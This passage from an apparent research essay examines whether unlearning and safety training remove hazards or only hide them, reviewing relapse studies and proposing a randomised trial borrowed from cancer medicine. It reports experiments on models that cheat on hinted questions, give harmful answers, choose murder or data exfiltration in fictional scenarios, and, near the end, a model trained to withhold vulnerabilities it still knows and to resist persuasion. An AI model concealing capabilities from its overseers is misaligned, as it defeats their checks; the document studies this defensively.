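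The researchers tried another add-on that mixed documents with deliberately false biology into the last stage of pretraining. It seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers think the false documents may have made the models focus more on biology and helped them exploit patterns in the test. An add-on trial would have counted the higher scores as harm from the add-on, though the documents had probably taught the models little real biology.

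### Add-ons that slow new learning

In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking helped mostly against attacks that used prompts or disturbed the model's activations. An add-on can also make a clean model slower to learn the hazard from retraining. This effect is the quantity b·d in the formula for the gap between the arms.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on facts about invented authors but left out 20 of them. They then applied four unlearning methods to the model, using a few facts it had never learned about each missing author. Finally, they trained the treated models on other facts about the same 20 authors and measured how easily they could extract what the models had learned.

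All the treated models learned a good deal, but they ended with lower scores than the untreated one. The extraction score rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with representation misdirection, and from 0.112 to 0.326 with negative preference optimisation. These increases were nearly equal, so the final scores of the two models differed mostly because their starting scores did. These models had no residue, but in an add-on trial a lower score after retraining would look like evidence of it.

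The team then designed a treatment specifically to block new learning by pushing chosen neurons into a range where they barely respond to training. This may be very useful for a company that publishes its weights, but it would be a poor add-on for testing removal, since it should work just as well on a model with no residue.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared filtering alone with filtering plus one of two add-ons. The study used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a hazard and filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. One add-on was representation misdirection after pretraining. The other, suppression during pretraining, interrupted normal training every 50 steps with a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the filtered-out documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well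 as a model trained on unfiltered text.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | With representation misdirection | With suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

Both add-ons helped, and suppression during pretraining helped far more in the larger models. Part of the benefit comes from the way the test works. If an add-on makes the model worse than a clean one, the model has to improve more to reach the fixed target, whether or not it learns more slowly. This could explain the small effect of representation misdirection, whose curve soon approached that of filtering alone. But it cannot explain the twentyfold effect of suppression in the largest model, because before retraining that model did slightly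 better on medical questions than the one with representation misdirection, yet it needed about 14 times as much text to reach the target.

The comparison is still weak evidence about what an add-on does when there is no residue. The largest filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, which is about the length of a novel and too little text to learn medicine from. The model may have picked up the style of medical papers, or it may already have learned a fair amount of medicine from text that the filter let through. If it had already learned that medicine, suppression during pretraining could have been acting partly on residue.

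### Unlearning followed by distillation

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used a primary measure intended to remove a capability. They trained models with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. In another experiment, they tried to remove multiplication and division from models that could also add and subtract. For both experiments, they also trained a model that had never been exposed to the target capability, so they knew how fast such a model would learn it.

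They began with an idealised kind of unlearning that no developer could normally carry out. They trained the exposed model to copy the never-exposed model's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. A developer who tested only the outputs could reasonably have believed that the Korean was gone. But when the researchers retrained both models on Korean, the exposed model learned it much faster, which showed that its weights still held something useful for Korean.

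After a network with random starting weights was trained to copy the same outputs, it relearned Korean about as slowly as the never-exposed model. Training one network to copy another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues therefore tried it as an add-on, applying an ordinary unlearning method to the exposed model and then distilling the result into a fresh network.

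To test for relapse, the researchers retrained the models on the forgotten material for 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded the most successful attack at each point. Models that had only undergone unlearning recovered the forgotten ability quickly, while those that were also distilled afterwards recovered it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the never-exposed model learned it. Distillation helped less after representation misdirection in the arithmetic experiment. That method had left the model with 6.8 per cent accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3 per cent after entropy maximisation, and distillation can pass any remaining ability on to the new network.

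Distilling into a fresh network costs nearly as much as training a model again. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues developed a version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the unlearned model to replace. With α at 0, nothing changes. With α and β both at 1, the model starts again from random weights. More damage made the models more resistant to relearning but costlier to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power.

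This is much better evidence about removal than the experiments on filtered models. Lee and colleagues did not set out to run a difference-in-differences analysis, but their experiments contain all four groups that one needs:

| | Without distillation | With distillation into a fresh network |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, then treated by unlearning | Relearns quickly | Relearns much more slowly |
| Never exposed | Relearns slowly | Relearns about as slowly |

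Distillation made a large difference to the models that had once known Korean but hardly any to those that had not. The gap among the treated models must therefore have come mainly from leftover knowledge of Korean, rather than from distillation simply making networks bad at learning. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers distilled the never-exposed model only into a completely fresh network, and a partly damaged network might learn more slowly for other reasons.

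They also tried UNDO on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, with a pretrained 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They had no Gemma model trained without this material for comparison. UNDO again slowed relearning under attack, but the models lost nearly 5 per cent on a test of general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute this loss to too little training during the repair, which used text amounting to only 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining data. The slower relearning could mean that UNDO removed residue, but general damage to the models could also have caused it.

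### Add-ons against bad behaviour

When the hazard is a behaviour, researchers usually have no model that was never exposed to it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. Researchers can instead deliberately train a bad behaviour into an ordinary model and use the original as the never-exposed model.

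He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, did this with two kinds of behaviour. In one, the model cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a planted hint. In the other, training on insecure computer code made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medication to a bored user. The researchers then tried to remove these behaviours, mainly in OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model, and repeated the cheating test on the smaller Qwen3-4B.

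One treatment was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of good answers. Another was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and learns from a score. The new method, PEARL, is a form of reinforcement learning that makes the model continue from partway through a bad answer so that it learns to recover.

PEARL on its own reduced cheating more than SFT did, and in GPT-OSS its effect also lasted better. GPT-OSS's cheating rate fell from 70.3 per cent to 2.0 with PEARL and 5.9 with SFT, then rose to 21.8 and 35.5 per cent respectively after retraining on 2,000 examples of cheating. In Qwen3-4B, PEARL reduced cheating to 1.6 per cent and SFT to 3.9, but SFT's effect held up better after retraining on 2,000 examples. These results compare one measure with another. Some models had SFT followed by reinforcement learning, which looks more like an add-on trial. The table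 shows how often GPT-OSS gave harmful answers before and after retraining on insecure code.

| Treatment | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on insecure code | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| SFT, three passes through the data | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| SFT, one pass, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
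| SFT, one pass, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The models trained with SFT alone had three passes through the data, while those that went on to reinforcement learning had only one. This is like comparing a large operation with a small operation plus drugs. If the models with reinforcement learning do better, the reinforcement learning may have helped, or the extra SFT passes may have done the other models some harm.

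He and colleagues also tested models that had only the single pass of SFT, a fairer control. Harmful answers in those models rose to between 7 and 9 per cent after 2,000 examples, but stayed around 1 per cent in models given PEARL after the single pass. PEARL therefore added some protection against the broad misbehaviour, but against cheating it was no more durable than the single pass alone.

But the benefit does not show that SFT had left residue. The original model, which had never had the bad training, picked up the behaviour faster than any of the treated models in the table. Training on insecure code evidently produces the behaviour even in a clean model, and the treatments made it harder to learn. That could explain PEARL's entire benefit. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend judging recovery against a retrained reference model. The original model serves that purpose here, and without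 it the rise from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent after SFT would look like the return of a suppressed hazard.

The original model's faster learning also doesn't prove that the treated models were free of residue, because they had been through safety training that the original model had not. A better reference would be the original model after the same SFT.

The retraining data also mattered. When the researchers retrained the models on 6,000 harmless mathematics and coding problems, the rate of harmful answers after SFT fell from 3.6 to 0.9 per cent. But cheating in GPT-OSS came back a little, rising from 5.9 to 11.1 per cent after SFT and from 2.0 to 4.1 per cent after PEARL.

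In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found that harmless retraining had a much larger effect. They used two published versions of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B. Other researchers had fine-tuned both on answers reflecting a philosophy of impermanence, intended to make the model less self-interested. One version had first gone through midtraining, an extra stage in which it read synthetic documents about that philosophy. The fine-tuning is the primary measure and the midtraining is the add-on, although the add-on came first, like chemotherapy before an operation.

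The hazard was the average rate of murder and exfiltration (secretly moving data out) in fictional scenarios. It was at least 40 per cent in the original Qwen model. In one evaluation, it was 12.3 per cent after fine-tuning alone and 4.3 per cent with midtraining as well. The researchers then trained both versions on ordinary, unrelated examples. At its worst point, the version with fine-tuning alone had lost 88 per cent of its improvement over the original model, compared with 39 per cent for the midtrained version.

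Ordinary examples are unlikely to teach a model to commit murder, so the relapse looks like the return of something the fine-tuning had only suppressed. But the original Qwen model wrote the answers in those examples, so training on them may have pulled the model back towards the original's habits in general, including the bad ones. Answers from a model without the hazard would have made a cleaner test. The experiment also had only one run of each version, and de la Fuente and Conmy describe the difference as strong directional evidence, not a precise estimate.

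*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found much less relapse. The study used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, acting as agents with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks for a patient's dose of a diabetes drug to be increased but doesn't give the new dose. One model made up a number before preference training for safety, but asked the user afterwards.

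Plaut next trained the safer models for helpfulness and measured how much of the improvement survived:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training alone) ÷ (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

A persistence of 0 means helpfulness training completely undid the safety training, and 1 means it had no effect on safety. The average was 0.84 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 0.90) at the less restrictive of two training settings. When Plaut reversed the order, hardly any of the gain in helpfulness remained after safety training.

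The helpfulness training was a relapse test, and possibly a weak one. No model received a second safety measure, so this experiment is not an add-on trial. If the helpfulness training had no effect on any model, safety after both kinds of training would equal safety after safety training alone, and persistence would be 1 however superficial the safety training had been. Plaut is sceptical that the helpfulness training was generally ineffective, but acknowledges the possibility and has not ruled it out. The models were also careless before any of this training, so low safety after helpfulness training alone does not show that helpfulness training can make a model less safe.

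### What the experiments lack

These studies repeated different parts of their experiments, and most of them repeated very little.

| Study | Primary measure | Add-on | What the researchers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Four retraining runs and three runs of other attacks |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering | Representation misdirection, or suppression during pretraining | Three retraining runs |
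| Lee and colleagues | Unlearning | Distillation | Five seeds for different amounts of damage, four for WMDP |
| He and colleagues | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Three seeds |
| De la Fuente and Conmy | Fine-tuning | Midtraining beforehand | Nothing |
| Plaut | Safety training | None | Three seeds and two evaluators for each of four models |

Retraining one model four times shows how much the attack varies, but not whether the safety measure would have worked as well on another model trained in the same way. He and colleagues used three seeds, but for each behaviour they reported only one seed for the training that created the badly behaved model. If that model happened to be unusually easy to treat, all three treated versions would share the advantage.

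Three independent runs per arm would not be enough either, unless the results were very consistent. If the add-on does nothing, all three runs with it will beat all three without it one time in 20. With five runs per arm, all five would beat the other five by chance only one time in 252. Five runs per arm are enough to detect an effect as large as that of distillation on small models, but far too few to detect residue that is present in only some of the runs.

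Circuit breaking also helped filtered models on some tests and not on others, so researchers could have reported success or failure depending on which test they chose. De la Fuente and Conmy preregistered the plan for one of their control experiments, but not for the comparison with midtraining. Two methods in their study seemed to differ by 8.3 percentage points, but the difference shrank to 0.2 points when they evaluated both in the same session.

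None of the studies describes assigning training runs to the arms at random. Random assignment matters less here than in medicine, because researchers can copy a model and give each copy a different treatment. It still matters when the arms have separate histories, as with the two published versions of Qwen, which may differ in more than the midtraining.

The studies included positive controls only by accident. Lee and colleagues' exposed model, which was trained to copy a never-exposed one, would make an excellent positive control because it passes every test of its outputs but is known to contain residue. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, the unfiltered model with circuit breaking served a similar purpose, because it relapsed after harmless retraining. Plaut had no model whose safety training was known to be superficial. Such a model could have shown whether helpfulness training was able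 to undo anything.

The newest of these studies, from November 2026, do not provide what is missing. The number of runs need not be the obstacle, at least for models of moderate size. Plaut's experiments covered 160 combinations of model, evaluator and settings, with three seeds for each. These 480 training runs took about 400 days of computing on a single graphics processor. The same amount of computing would have been enough for a trial of a single add-on with about 240 runs in each arm.

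## How a randomised add-on trial on AI models would be run

A research group with that much computing power could run a full trial if it used small open models and a harmless subject in place of the hazard. Many of the choices of model, subject and threshold are matters of judgement, so the group should make them before it sees any results.

### The models and the invented subject

The trial should start from several separately pretrained models, since copies of one model would share all its peculiarities. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes a suitable set, which extends the small open Pythia models to ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes. The trial would use the ten models of one size.

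For the hazard, the group could invent a chemistry of 400 substances and write one question about each. Each question would have 20 possible answers, so guessing would score 5 per cent. For half of the substances the answer would be arbitrary, for example a solvent drawn at random from a list. For the other half it would follow from a few hidden rules about how substances react. As in Deeb and Roger's tests, a model that gets an arbitrary answer right after retraining on other substances must have kept the knowledge. But a model could work out the rules afresh from examples, as can happen with real skills such as hacking.

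The group would train 16 exposed models from each of the ten pretrained models, each with its own seed, by mixing documents about the chemistry into a large amount of ordinary text. It would train 16 never-exposed models in the same way, but with documents about an invented country instead, giving 160 models of each kind. Deeb and Roger found that unlearning looks better on facts taught by fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining, so the ordinary text should greatly outweigh the invented documents, and the models should train on more ordinary text afterwards.

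The group then applies the primary measure, for example unlearning by gradient difference, to every exposed model. A model enters the trial only if it now scores close to 5 per cent, as an adjuvant trial takes only patients with no detectable cancer after surgery. The group trains replacements for the models that fail this check and reports how many failed. For the positive controls, it copies 40 exposed models and briefly trains the copies to decline questions about the chemistry, which should hide the knowledge without removing much of it.

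### The groups and the sham add-on

The group makes three copies of each of these models. One copy gets no further training, one gets the add-on, and one gets a sham add-on, which uses the same amount of computing but is not expected to remove the hazard. The table shows the relapse rates to expect if 40 per cent of the treated models contain residue and the add-on prevents half of the relapses that residue causes.

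| | Nothing more | Sham add-on | Add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated with the primary measure | 42% | 42% | 24% |
| Never exposed | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Positive control | 90% | 90% | 45% |

The add-on should act on residue without making new learning harder. Distillation is a good candidate because Lee and colleagues found that it hardly changed how fast a never-exposed model learned the hazard. Its sham would be ordinary training on the same harmless text. If the add-on targets a particular subject, as representation misdirection does, a better sham is the same method aimed at an unrelated invented subject, because this also reproduces any general damage the method does to the model.

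The copies with no further training are still necessary, because a sham can do harm. Retraining on harmless text was enough to undo circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. If sham training brought the hazard back like this, a useless add-on would seem effective by comparison. If relapse rose after the sham in the treated models but not in the never-exposed ones, that would point to residue.

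### What counts as a patient

The experimental unit in this trial is the training run. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines an experimental unit as the smallest entity that researchers can independently assign to a treatment. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, offer the rule of thumb that "sample size is where you randomise". They checked 200 papers in which researchers treated animals and measured the effects on their offspring. The researchers had clearly counted the right unit in only 22 per cent of the papers, and in 46 per cent they had inflated their sample size by counting measurements that were not independent.

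With language models, it is easy to mistake repeated answers for independent samples, because another thousand answers cost almost nothing. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of an analysis that treats 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 participants and gets a falsely narrow confidence interval. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that if researchers query each model 20 times and average the results, the sample size is the number of models. In the chemistry trial, a run may answer hundreds of questions, but together they show only whether that one run relapsed.

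An error bar based on the questions alone would be too narrow, because results also vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when the same training was repeated with different seeds, the variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual sampling error.

Some behaviours vary greatly from one training run to the next. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B on an arithmetic puzzle 20 times, changing only the seed. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. The finished models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles, and when they failed, they admitted it between 26 and 90 per cent of the time.

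The standard deviation of the admission rate was 19 percentage points. With that much variation, two arms of three runs each would typically differ by about 12 points even if both received the same treatment. They would differ by more than 30 points about one time in 20.

Runs vary less when training specifies exactly when a behaviour should occur. Feng, Goodman and colleagues also taught models to say "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether to say it, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined it, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly. In smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models, they did not see such a large spread in admissions of failure. A trial aimed at a behaviour may therefore need many more runs than one aimed at knowledge, but only a pilot with the model in question can show whether it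 does.

The right unit also depends on the claim. Lazic and colleagues point out that testing many mice from one outbred strain and one inbred strain cannot show that outbred mice are cleverer than inbred ones. Likewise, testing a hundred copies of one treated model cannot show how well the primary measure works in general. But a developer often wants to know only about the model it plans to release, and then it should test copies of that model. If that model behaved like the positive controls in the table, 16 copies per arm would usually be enough to show that the add-on helped.

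### What randomisation adds when models can be copied

Doctors randomise because they cannot give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point. AI researchers can come close to doing this by copying one treated model into both arms. The arms then start with the same weights, and therefore the same residue, so they are better balanced than random assignment could make them. Medicine's nearest equivalent is a trial that treats one of a patient's eyes and leaves the other untreated.

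Trial arms that start as exact copies of a model soon diverge. Feng, Goodman and colleagues stopped one training run halfway, made ten exact copies of its state, and continued each with different random sampling. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the copies ended up admitting between 11 and 88 per cent of their failures. Comparing one copy with the add-on to one without it would therefore show almost nothing about the add-on's effect.

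Small hardware effects can do the same. The team split the same batches of training data into smaller pieces in six ways. The mathematics was identical, but the computer rounded its results differently, and the admission rate ranged from 19 to 85 per cent. Changing the type of graphics processor could also alter a model's output from the first training step. A group that ran all its add-on models on new machines and all its sham models on old ones would therefore have to assume that the machines favoured neither arm.

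Random allocation makes that assumption unnecessary. For each model, the group would set up three slots, each with its own seed, machine and place in the queue. Once these were fixed, a computer would randomly assign the add-on to one slot, the sham to another and nothing to the third. Randomisation also justifies the statistical test, which calculates how often random allocation alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

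The choice of checkpoint (a saved version of a model from some point in its training) needs similar protection. A treatment produces many checkpoints, and a researcher who has seen how they respond to retraining could pick one that favours the result they want. Copying that checkpoint into every arm would not correct the bias. The group should fix the training step in advance or draw it at random, and decide whether each model is eligible before anyone knows its allocation. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, calls this allocation concealment and notes that, unlike blinding, it is always possible.

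Blinding, or masking, keeps people from knowing which treatment a participant had. In this trial, a script would replace every model's name with a random code before the relapse test. Blinding is still needed when scoring is automatic, because people decide whether a run has crashed, whether to repeat it, and whether an odd result is a software error.

Unequal tuning effort is harder to prevent. If a researcher tries 50 settings for the add-on and two for the primary measure, the add-on will probably look better than it should. Random allocation cannot fix this, so the group should give every treatment the same amount of tuning, use pilot models that never enter the trial, and then freeze the settings.

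### The relapse test

The relapse test retrains each model on part of the invented chemistry and asks about the rest. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes an experiment that unlearned a set of facts in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model until it got none of them right. Retraining on 10 per cent of those facts raised accuracy on the others to more than 60 per cent in the worst case. The trial could follow this design by retraining on 40 of the 400 substances, half of them arbitrary, and testing on the other 360. A small retraining set also gives a clean model fewer examples to learn the rules from.

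The format of the retraining text needs care. In their 2025 paper on inconclusive evaluations, Feng, Xu and colleagues observed that relearning tends to take fewer examples when the text has the same format as the unlearning data. A group that unlearns with question-and-answer pairs and retrains on encyclopedia articles could therefore miss residue that a better-informed attacker would find. Feng, Xu and colleagues also warn that even training on the retain set can teach a model something about the forget set if the two are related. The never-exposed models will show how much text in any chosen format teaches.

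The group would measure every model before retraining and again after 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps. A model would count as relapsed when its accuracy on the held-out rule-based questions reached half the average accuracy of the exposed models before treatment. In the pilot, the group would find the largest amount of retraining at which no more than about one in ten never-exposed models relapsed, and the main comparison would use that amount. The other measurements would show how quickly the hazard comes back. Accuracy on the arbitrary questions would be a separate outcome.

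### How many runs the trial needs

The table shows how many models each group needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent significance level. The left column uses the expected relapse rates given above. The right column assumes that only one treated model in ten contains residue, so 18 per cent of treated models would relapse without the add-on and 13.5 per cent with it.

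| Comparison | Residue in 40% of treated models | Residue in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Primary measure with and without the add-on, separate models | 106 | 1,028 |
| The same, with matched copies | 77 | 835 |
| Add-on's effect on treated models minus its effect on never-exposed ones, matched copies | 115 | 1,528 |
| Primary measure alone against never-exposed models | 29 | 295 |

Matching reduces the number of models needed by about a quarter when residue is common, because the two copies of a model either both contain it or both lack it. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) similarly matched automated searches by starting them from identical initial samples, so that chance differences in those samples did not affect the comparison. Matching cannot remove every source of chance. When the researchers ran one search eight times with the same initial samples and seed, scores still varied on 23 of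 the 120 tasks, because the language model behind the search did not always respond in the same way.

The last row confirms that researchers who have never-exposed models should rely mainly on the direct comparison. Residue in one model out of ten is hard to detect by any method. With 160 models per group, even the direct comparison would detect it only a little more than half the time.

These calculations depend on guesses about relapse rates, and a small pilot will not improve those guesses much. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) used six training runs to estimate how many would be needed to detect differences in fairness between speech models, and described its figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude. A standard deviation estimated from six runs can easily be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 times the true value. Because the required sample grows with the square of the standard deviation,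 an underestimate from a pilot that small could make the trial several times too small.

A group that can afford only a few runs could use an exact sign-flip test. It takes the difference within each matched pair and asks how the results would look if the add-on did nothing, in which case every difference would be as likely to favour one arm as the other. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of signs. Even if every pair favours the add-on, the two-sided p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance) cannot be lower than

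p = 2 / 2ⁿ

With three pairs, the lowest possible p-value on this test is 0.25, so a trial with three seeds cannot reach significance however well the add-on works. The lowest possible p-value is 0.031 with six pairs and 0.008 with eight.

Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, shows how a result from one seed can mislead. The study trained a language model to repair plans, using training examples chosen either by an external program that checked whether a plan was valid or by the model itself. With the first seed, training on the program's choices led to 102 valid plans out of 160, compared with 69 for the model's choices. Salas then repeated the comparison with eight new seeds. The program's choices did clearly better with two seeds, the model's choices did clearly better with one, and there was no clear difference with the other five (p = 0.37). Training on the program's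 choices did beat no training at all with all eight seeds (p = 0.008, the minimum possible).

In the chemistry trial, the sign-flip test would be a useful check on the main analysis. The 160 treated models come from only ten pretrained models, and those in the same family, meaning those with the same pretrained parent, may resemble each other. The group could average the difference between arms within each family and test the ten averages. The lowest possible p-value would be 0.002, and a result driven by one or two unusual families would give a much higher one.

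### The rule for each verdict

The group should check the positive controls first. If fewer than 80 per cent of those given no further training relapse, the relapse test is too weak and the trial cannot show whether the hazard was removed. If the add-on fails to help the positive controls, the comparisons involving the add-on are uninformative, but the direct comparison with never-exposed models can still be used.

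| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Models with only the primary measure relapse more often than never-exposed models | Residue remains |
| They do better than never-exposed models on the arbitrary questions after retraining | Residue remains |
| The add-on, compared with the sham, helps treated models more than never-exposed ones | Residue remains, if the primary measure has not changed how the add-on works |
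| The add-on helps treated and never-exposed models about equally | The add-on slows new learning, and its benefit says nothing about residue |
| None of the tests finds residue, and treated and never-exposed models relapse at rates within ten points of each other | Removal, to within that margin |
| Anything else | Undecided |

Any of three comparisons can lead to the conclusion that residue remains, so each should use a significance level of about 1.7 per cent to keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5 per cent. At that level, the comparison that needs the largest sample requires about 153 models per group if residue is common. If both kinds of model truly relapse 10 per cent of the time, the equivalence test needs about 155 per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that their relapse rates differ by less than ten percentage points. Showing that they differ by less than five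 points would take about 620 per group.

A verdict of removal would therefore still leave some doubt. If 90 per cent of models that contain residue relapse, and 10 per cent of clean models do, a ten-point difference in relapse rates would mean that one in eight treated models still contains residue. The group should report that figure with the verdict.

The relapse rates also give an estimate of ε, the number that limits how far treated models may differ from never-exposed ones in the formal definition of unlearning. The organisers of the competition described in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* trained many models of each kind with different seeds and looked for rules that could tell the two kinds apart. Each rule has two error rates, which they converted into an estimate of ε:

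ε = max{ ln[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] }

FPR is the share of treated models that the rule mistakes for never-exposed ones, and FNR is the share of never-exposed models that it mistakes for treated ones. The trial's rule could be to call a model treated if it relapses. With relapse rates of 42 per cent in treated models and 10 per cent in never-exposed ones, FPR is 0.58 and FNR is 0.10. If δ is zero, ε is ln(0.42/0.10), or about 1.4. The primary measure would be far from exact unlearning, for which ε is zero. Another rule might separate the models better, so the true ε could be higher.

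### From small models to large ones

König and colleagues' four kinds of validity help to show how far a result from this trial would apply to a commercial model. Two of them should be easy to achieve. Statistical validity means that the estimate is reliable despite chance, which requires enough runs. Random allocation provides internal validity, because separate training runs do not normally affect one another.

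External validity, whether the effect carries over to other models, is a serious worry. König and colleagues cite a case in which small models accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model trained with 1,000 times as much computing. But that prediction concerned the same kind of training on a larger scale, and they also list many failures when the training data or settings changed. A hazard that appears only above a certain size cannot be studied in models below that size. The group could repeat the trial at several of the PolyPythias sizes to see whether residue becomes more or less common as models grow, though a trend would only suggest what happens in larger models, not prove it.

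The result can depend on the subject being unlearned as well as on the model. *UNO* (2025) tested unlearning in image generators and compared the unlearned models' relearning with that of models trained without the forgotten images. After relearning, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the never-exposed model on handwritten digits, but 33 to 53 per cent more on photographs of faces. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes are unreliable, but the reversal is a good reason to use a second invented subject.

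Construct validity is the extent to which an experiment measures what it is meant to measure. Adding invented documents to an already pretrained model is easier than including them in pretraining, but König and colleagues note that doing so can change the result. Models tend to memorise text that they see many times during fine-tuning, whereas they often forget text that they saw once, early in pretraining. As a result, experiments that use fine-tuning tend to overstate how much private data a model reveals. Deeb and Roger found that such well-memorised facts were easier to unlearn, although one might expect them to be harder to remove. The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict, and a better trial would put the invented documents into pretraining.

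A model's recall of facts about imaginary solvents is also a poor measure of whether someone could make a weapon with its help. A model can reconstruct some real hazardous information from general knowledge, which it cannot do with facts drawn at random. A small trial of this kind can show that an unlearning method leaves residue under favourable conditions, or that an add-on reduces it, but not that the same method would remove a real capability from a large model.

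### What the reporting standards offer

Medicine has a well-established standard for reporting trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist of 30 items, including the trial's registration, its full protocol, how the sample size was chosen and what happened to every participant. Extensions cover trials with several arms, equivalence trials, and within-person trials, which are the closest match to copying one model into several arms. Hopewell and colleagues state that the checklist does not recommend how to design or analyse a trial.

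Several of the items address practices that are more tempting in AI research than in medicine. Recruiting more patients takes months, but a laboratory can add ten seeds overnight and stop as soon as the result looks good. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that five interim analyses at the usual 5 per cent level raise the risk of a false positive to about 19 per cent. The group should fix the number of runs in its registered plan, or use a stricter threshold for each early look. It should also account for every run it started, including those that crashed.

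*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives 33 guidelines for trials that randomise people rather than AI models. One group gets access to an AI system, another does not, and the researchers compare how well the two groups perform. The guidelines therefore do not cover seeds, checkpoints or relapse tests. Much of the advice still applies to trials on models, such as fixing the exact version of the model and choosing a unit of randomisation that prevents one participant's treatment from affecting another.

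Kelly and colleagues also recommend a significance level of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims. A sign-flip test would need at least nine matched pairs to meet that standard. Comparing 42 with 24 per cent would require about 181 models per arm instead of 106, or about 130 instead of 77 with matched copies.

Under one proposal, the strength of a claim would depend on how far outsiders can check it. The proposal has four levels. At the first, researchers disclose what they did. At the second they share their data and code, at the third an independent party verifies them, and at the fourth others repeat the work. A trial on real weapons knowledge could hardly get past the first level, because sharing the retraining data would be dangerous. If the trial used an invented chemistry instead, the researchers could publish every document, model and script.

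Independent checking matters most when a developer tests its own safety measure. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a review of 75 studies found that industry-funded research, mostly randomised trials, reached favourable conclusions 34 per cent more often than other research. A developer could reduce suspicion of bias by letting an outside group hold the allocation codes and run the relapse test.

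## Where the comparison with cancer fails

Even a trial run by outsiders, with enough models in every group, would rely on a comparison with cancer that fails in several ways. Some of the differences matter a great deal when a trial finds no residue, but little when it finds some.

### Residue does not grow by itself

Oncologists can wait for leftover cancer to grow, but researchers have to draw out whatever remains of a hazard in a model, so the relapse rate depends on the method they use. A hazard that doesn't appear in one test may still appear when an attacker tries something else.

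An experiment by Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, shows how much the choice of test matters. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to find software vulnerabilities but withhold the hard ones, so that other researchers could practise drawing out hidden knowledge. They trained the model first to withhold, then to resist persuasion, and finally to keep withholding after retraining. After each step, its private reasoning named the hard vulnerabilities about as often as before. Finding vulnerabilities can be a hazardous capability, so each step resembles a safety measure that hides a hazard without removing it. The table shows the percentage of hard vulnerabilities the model disclosed.

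| Relapse test | Original model | Taught to withhold | Also trained against persuasion | Also trained against retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten rounds of persuasion | 77 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining on ordinary chat | 32 | 29 | 23 | 3 |
| Retraining on chat in pirate English | 29 | 31 | 35 | 3 |
| Retraining on a weaker model's answers | 24 | 29 | 43 | 8 |

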